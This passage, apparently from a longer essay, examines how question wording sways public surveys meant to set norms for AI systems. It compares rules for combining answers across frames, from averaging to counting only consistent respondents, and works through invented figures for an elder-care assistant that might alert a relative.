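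That guarantee does not carry over to majorities. In the earlier example of three rules for allocating a kidney, each rule lost to one of the others by majority vote, and this would happen in every frame if wording had no effect. When Bernheim and Rangel extend their principle to groups, they require unanimity. An outcome can be improved on only if there is an alternative that everyone unambiguously chooses over it. Few norms for AI could meet that standard, and a norm-setter that applies the principle to majorities instead cannot rely on their proof.

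The rule is attractive because nobody can attribute the result to the choice among the tested wordings. Removing this source of error modestly supports the correctness claim. The rule also gives some support to the consent claim, although the people who would agree under every wording might make up less than half of the population, as with the choice of surgery for lung cancer.

The rule's main drawback is that it often gives no answer, because each added frame can only eliminate majorities. The AI system still has to act in these cases, and it usually keeps its current behaviour, which may not have majority support either.

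A norm-setter can sometimes justify leaving out a wording. Bernheim and Rangel would disregard choices that people make while misunderstanding their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the street, which doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Similarly, a norm-setter could drop a wording if a comprehension test showed that many respondents had misread it. The test has to measure understanding, because a norm-setter that dropped a wording for producing an unwelcome answer would be choosing the result.

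### Counting only consistent respondents

Norm-setters can also estimate the opinion of people whose answer does not depend on the frame. Goldin and Reck show how to do this even when each person has answered only once. Let *H* be the share who choose an option in the frame that favours it and *L* the share who choose it in the other frame.

The method assumes that nobody answers against the direction of the frame. For the philosophers, this means that nobody would choose the certain programme after reading about deaths but reject it after reading about lives saved. The 21% who chose it after reading about deaths would then have chosen it in either frame. Likewise, the 32% who rejected it after reading about lives saved would have rejected it in either frame. Because the researchers assigned the frames at random, each percentage is an estimate for the whole group. The share of consistent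 respondents is

*L* + (1 − *H*) = 0.21 + 0.32 = 0.53,

and the share of them who choose the certain programme is

*L* / (*L* + 1 − *H*) = 0.21 / 0.53 ≈ 0.40.

Fifty-three percent of the philosophers are consistent, and about 40% of those choose the certain programme, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The table compares the three rules.

| Rule | Calculation | Result for the certain programme |
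|---|---|---|
| Average the frames | (68% + 21%) / 2 | 44.5%, so it loses |
| Require a majority in every frame | 68% and 21% | No verdict for either programme |
| Count only consistent respondents | 21 / (21 + 32) | About 40% of the consistent 53%, so it loses |

It is no coincidence that the first and last rules agree. If *s* is the share of consistent respondents and *g* the share of them who choose the option, the average of two equally used frames is *sg* + (1 − *s*)/2, and therefore

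average − ½ = *s* × (*g* − ½).

If the assumption about direction holds, the two rules always put the majority on the same side. Averaging makes the majority look narrower, here by a factor of 0.53.

The assumption may be false. Suppose that 5% of the philosophers would choose the certain programme only after reading about deaths. The formula wrongly counts them as consistent supporters when they see that frame and as consistent opponents when they see the other. Without them, 16% always choose the certain programme and 27% always reject it. The consistent share falls to 43%, and 37% of that group choose the certain programme. Errors of this kind always push the estimate towards 50%, so the true figure for the philosophers is at most about 40%. According to Goldin and Reck's *Framing Effects in Survey Research* (2016), the estimate is still less biased than the pooled average.

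Researchers cannot confirm the assumption that a frame shifts everyone's answers in the same direction unless they question the same people under both frames. They can find evidence against it, though, such as a frame that shifts women's answers one way and men's the other.

### The people whose answers follow the frame

The calculation leaves out the other 47% of the philosophers, whose answers depended on the frame. Some of them may have a real preference that the frame overrides, and it could differ from that of the consistent group. For instance, people who find the two programmes almost equally good are easier to sway, and they may tend to lean towards the same one. The omission doesn't matter if, as one view holds, people whose answer depends on the frame have no opinion to count.

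Goldin and Reck examine this problem using data from an American company that changed how employees joined its pension plan. Participation was 49% when new employees had to sign up and 86% when the company enrolled them unless they opted out. By the formula, 63% of employees were consistent, and 78% of those preferred to take part. Estimating what the others wanted requires further assumptions. If they had the same preferences as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay, 71% wanted to take part. In a model where people accept the default because little is at stake for them, the figure was 56%.

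Let *x* be the share of the remaining 47% of philosophers who really favour the certain programme. Its support among all philosophers is then 21% + 47% × *x*, which lies between 21% and 68%. It would have a majority if *x* were above about 62%, even though most consistent respondents reject it. If some people answer against the direction of the frame, its support could be anywhere from 0% to 89%.

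An option can lose under every wording and still be what most people prefer. Suppose 45% of people choose it under one wording, and an entirely different 45% choose it under a second wording. If all of them really prefer it, then 90% of people prefer an option that lost both polls. This is an extreme case, but Goldin and Reck prove that the percentages alone cannot rule it out.

They also suggest an experiment to learn more about the people who follow the frame. The researcher changes something that makes people easier to sway but does not affect their preferences, such as time pressure or having to memorise a ten-digit number. In a hypothetical example about letting a company use customers' data, 75% of people are consistent under one condition, and 53% of those consistent people favour allowing it. Under another condition, 95% are consistent, but only 47% of those favour it. The people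 who became consistent must have been mostly opposed (only 25% were in favour), and including them reverses the majority. Such a condition may be hard to find for moral questions, since asking academics to reflect did not make them less sensitive to the frame.

The argument for this rule is that it excludes answers produced by the question itself. This gives some support to the correctness claim, but people can be wrong even when their opinions stay the same across wordings. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method misses any bias that affects people equally in every frame. The rule is a poor basis for consent, because a norm would also bind the 47% whose answers the calculation ignores.

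### Showing both frames and asking again

The norm-setter can show people the opposing descriptions and then ask for a considered answer, instead of correcting the answers afterwards. The Program for Public Consultation's *What is Public Consultation?* says that standard polls work well on issues people have already thought about carefully. For other issues, it recommends first giving respondents key information and a wide range of arguments. That recommendation applies to most proposed AI norms because they are new to respondents.

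The programme's online surveys brief people on current proposals. Supporters and opponents review the content for accuracy and balance, according to Voice of the People, an American group that works with the programme. Respondents can reread the arguments and take as long as they need. Deliberative polls take several days, and a bipartisan committee reviews the briefing.

This approach can help with both claims. Seeing both descriptions largely removed the framing effect in Druckman's experiment. People who have heard the objections to a norm also know better what they are agreeing to.

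Even when respondents read both descriptions of a choice, the first can influence their final answer, so a norm-setter should vary the order and report the results for each order separately. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changing how choices are presented, or training people with feedback, might reduce bias more than reflection does. But feedback requires someone to know the right answer, which is what people disagree about on a moral question.

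After several days of argument, participants may no longer think like the people they represent. Other members of the public have not read the briefing, and some would have rejected the norm that the participants approved. The norm-setter therefore can't say that the public consented to the norm, though it can report what people like them concluded after hearing both sides.

### Letting participants choose the wording

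Participants could also write the question, by proposing several wordings and voting on which to use before anyone votes on the norm. Anthropic's public exercise let participants submit statements, but the organisers worded the final principles.

A vote on wordings is appealing because nobody imposes the words, so it mainly serves the consent claim. But the vote needs a question too, and someone has to word it. Bernheim and Rangel raise this problem about any attempt to settle conflicting choices by asking people which choice should count. The answer is another choice, made under its own frame. People could then choose between frames for that choice, and so on with no natural stopping point, and the verdict at each level might conflict with the one below.

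If people vote on the wording, those who know which version helps their side will vote for it, so the dispute over the norm will start with that vote. A separate panel, chosen at random and unaware of how each version affects answers, would be less able to do this. Even so, a popular wording may not help people judge well, so voting on it does little to support the claim that the majority's answer is correct.

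### Matching the situation in which the AI will act

A norm-setter can choose the question that describes a situation most like those its AI system will face. For example, a pollster might show people a conversation in which a user asks an assistant to keep a secret, rather than ask whether assistants should respect users' privacy. A specific case can reveal consequences that people overlook when they approve a general rule, as some Americans apparently did when they said that the law should "always" permit abortion. This makes people's consent better informed, because they can see more clearly what they are agreeing to, but it makes their answers more likely to be correct only if the realistic description also improves their judgement.

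Bernheim and Rangel discuss a person who chooses one option in advance and another when the time comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it was made away from temptation. Others would trust the later one because the person can then appreciate what is at stake. We can't tell which view is right from the choices alone. For example, a user in distress may want an assistant to tell nobody, even though a week earlier the same user would have asked it to call a friend in that situation.

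A survey question could describe the same conversation with an AI system from the point of view of the user, a worried relative or someone the user might harm, and each version could produce a different majority. AI systems also deal with many people and situations, so a single vivid case may be unlike most of the cases a norm will cover.

### Setting no single norm

If no majority holds across the wordings tested, the norm-setter can let each user choose. It can also decide by moral argument, law or expert advice, and say openly that public opinion did not settle the question. Both options avoid claiming a mandate that the poll did not provide. Neither requires a majority to be right or to have consented, although users who choose a setting do consent to it individually.

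Framing still affects the outcome when users are left to choose. The default at the pension company changed participation by 37 percentage points, although every employee was free to choose. Similarly, a developer that turns on a setting in its assistant by default will decide the matter for many users. It could instead require users to choose before they use the feature, but it would still have to decide how to describe the options.

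User choice is also unsuitable when other people bear the harm. Someone planning a fraud, for example, should not be able to choose whether an assistant helps with it. The norm-setter has to decide, and it has to justify its decision without relying on the poll. Critics will say that a private company has no standing to make such a decision. Admitting that the public is divided does not answer that objection, but it lets critics argue with the company's actual reasons.

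### Choosing which frames to test

Each rule that combines answers depends on which frames the norm-setter includes. Suppose the norm-setter adds another "lives saved" version of the philosophers' problem, and 68% again choose the certain programme. The average over three frames rises from 44.5% to 52.3%, so the certain programme now wins even though nobody has changed their mind. A norm-setter can therefore easily manipulate an average by adding near copies of a favourable wording.

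Adding near copies of a wording has little effect on the estimate for consistent respondents, but adding an extreme wording can reverse it. Suppose a new description makes the certain programme so attractive that 90% of the philosophers choose it. If we again assume that nobody answers against a frame's direction, only 10% reject the programme in every frame, while 21% still choose it in every frame. The consistent group shrinks to 31% of the philosophers, and 68% of that group favour the certain programme. The estimate reverses because most of those who had consistently rejected the programme choose it under the new wording, and so no longer count as consistent.

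The rule that requires a majority in every frame has the opposite weakness, since anyone can block a norm by writing one sufficiently hostile question. Norm-setters therefore have to judge which frames are reasonable whichever of these rules they use, but some safeguards make that judgement harder to abuse.

One option is to publish the wordings in advance, along with the rule for combining the answers and the conditions for leaving out a frame. Otherwise, a norm-setter could look at the results and pick whichever combination supports the norm it wants.

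Opponents of a proposed norm should also write their own versions of the question. Each side could submit the wording it considers fairest, and the other side could object if that wording misstated a fact or described a different policy. The Norwegian survey on assisted dying is a partial model. Magelssen and colleagues based its two versions on earlier surveys with contrasting approaches. They also asked two laypeople and two survey experts, none of whom knew the study's purpose, to comment on a draft, and then removed three questions and made small changes to two others.

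A third safeguard is to accept a majority only if the average support across two wordings exceeds 50% by more than the gap between them. If two wordings give 64% and 54%, both show a majority, but the average of 59% is only 9 points above half and the gap is 10. An untested wording slightly less favourable than the second could overturn the majority. If the wordings give 72% and 60%, the average is 16 points above half and the gap is 12, so the majority passes. This test is stricter than requiring a majority under both wordings, which makes sense because nobody can test every wording.

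Finally, the norm-setter should report the results for each frame separately. Readers who see 68% for one frame and 21% for the other can tell that the wording largely determined the answer, which they couldn't tell from the 44.5% average.

### An invented example

The following case and its figures are invented. A company makes an AI assistant for older people who live alone. It is considering a norm that if a user says they have stopped taking their heart medicine and asks the assistant to tell nobody, the assistant would alert a relative the user has named as a contact.

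The company expects 10 in every 100 such users to come to serious harm without an alert, and 2 in every 100 with one. It randomly divides 2,000 people into two equal groups. The first group reads these figures, and the second reads that 90 in 100 would be unharmed without an alert and 98 in 100 with one. The norm is supported by 66% of the first group and 46% of the second.

The company also tests three other wordings on 1,000 new people each. After collecting the first answers, it shows the original 2,000 people both descriptions and asks them again.

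| Rule | Invented result | Verdict on the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that both sides accept, with both sets of numbers | 53% in favour | Too close to call |
| Average of the two original frames | 56% in favour | Majority in favour |
| Majority in every original frame | 66% and 46% in favour | No verdict |
| Consistent respondents | 57.5% in favour, among 80% of people | Majority in favour |
| Both frames shown, then asked again | 57% or 52% in favour, depending on the first frame | Probably a narrow majority in favour |
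| Wording chosen by a separate panel | 44% in favour | Majority against |
| Realistic conversation between a user and the assistant | 41% in favour | Majority against |
| No single norm | No majority needed | Each user decides |

If the company chose a rule only after seeing this table, it could claim public support for either alerting relatives or keeping the secret, so it should have announced its rule beforehand. The average is only 6 points above half, while the gap between the two original frames is 20 points, so the norm fails the test that the margin must be larger than the shift. Showing people both descriptions reduces the gap to 5 points, which suggests that much of the original difference came from how the company presented the numbers. But the remaining majority is small, and most people who read the realistic conversation oppose the alert.

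The company would do best to leave this decision to users, who bear most of the risk. During set-up, the assistant could show both sets of numbers and ask whether it should alert the contact in such a case, with neither answer preselected. Some users, such as those with advanced dementia, may be unable to choose. Bernheim and Rangel also accept that choice is an insufficient guide for people with dementia. For these users, the company would need to rely on medical and legal advice, and should say so.

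A second proposed norm is that the assistant should call an ambulance if a user reports chest pain and then stops responding. Suppose 91% of people support it when they read about deaths and 84% when they read about survival. The average of 87.5% is 37.5 points above half, and the two results differ by only 7 points. At least 75% of people would support the norm under both wordings, even if some would support it only under the survival wording. If the wordings written by opponents also produce large majorities, the company can adopt the norm and publish the result for each wording with it.
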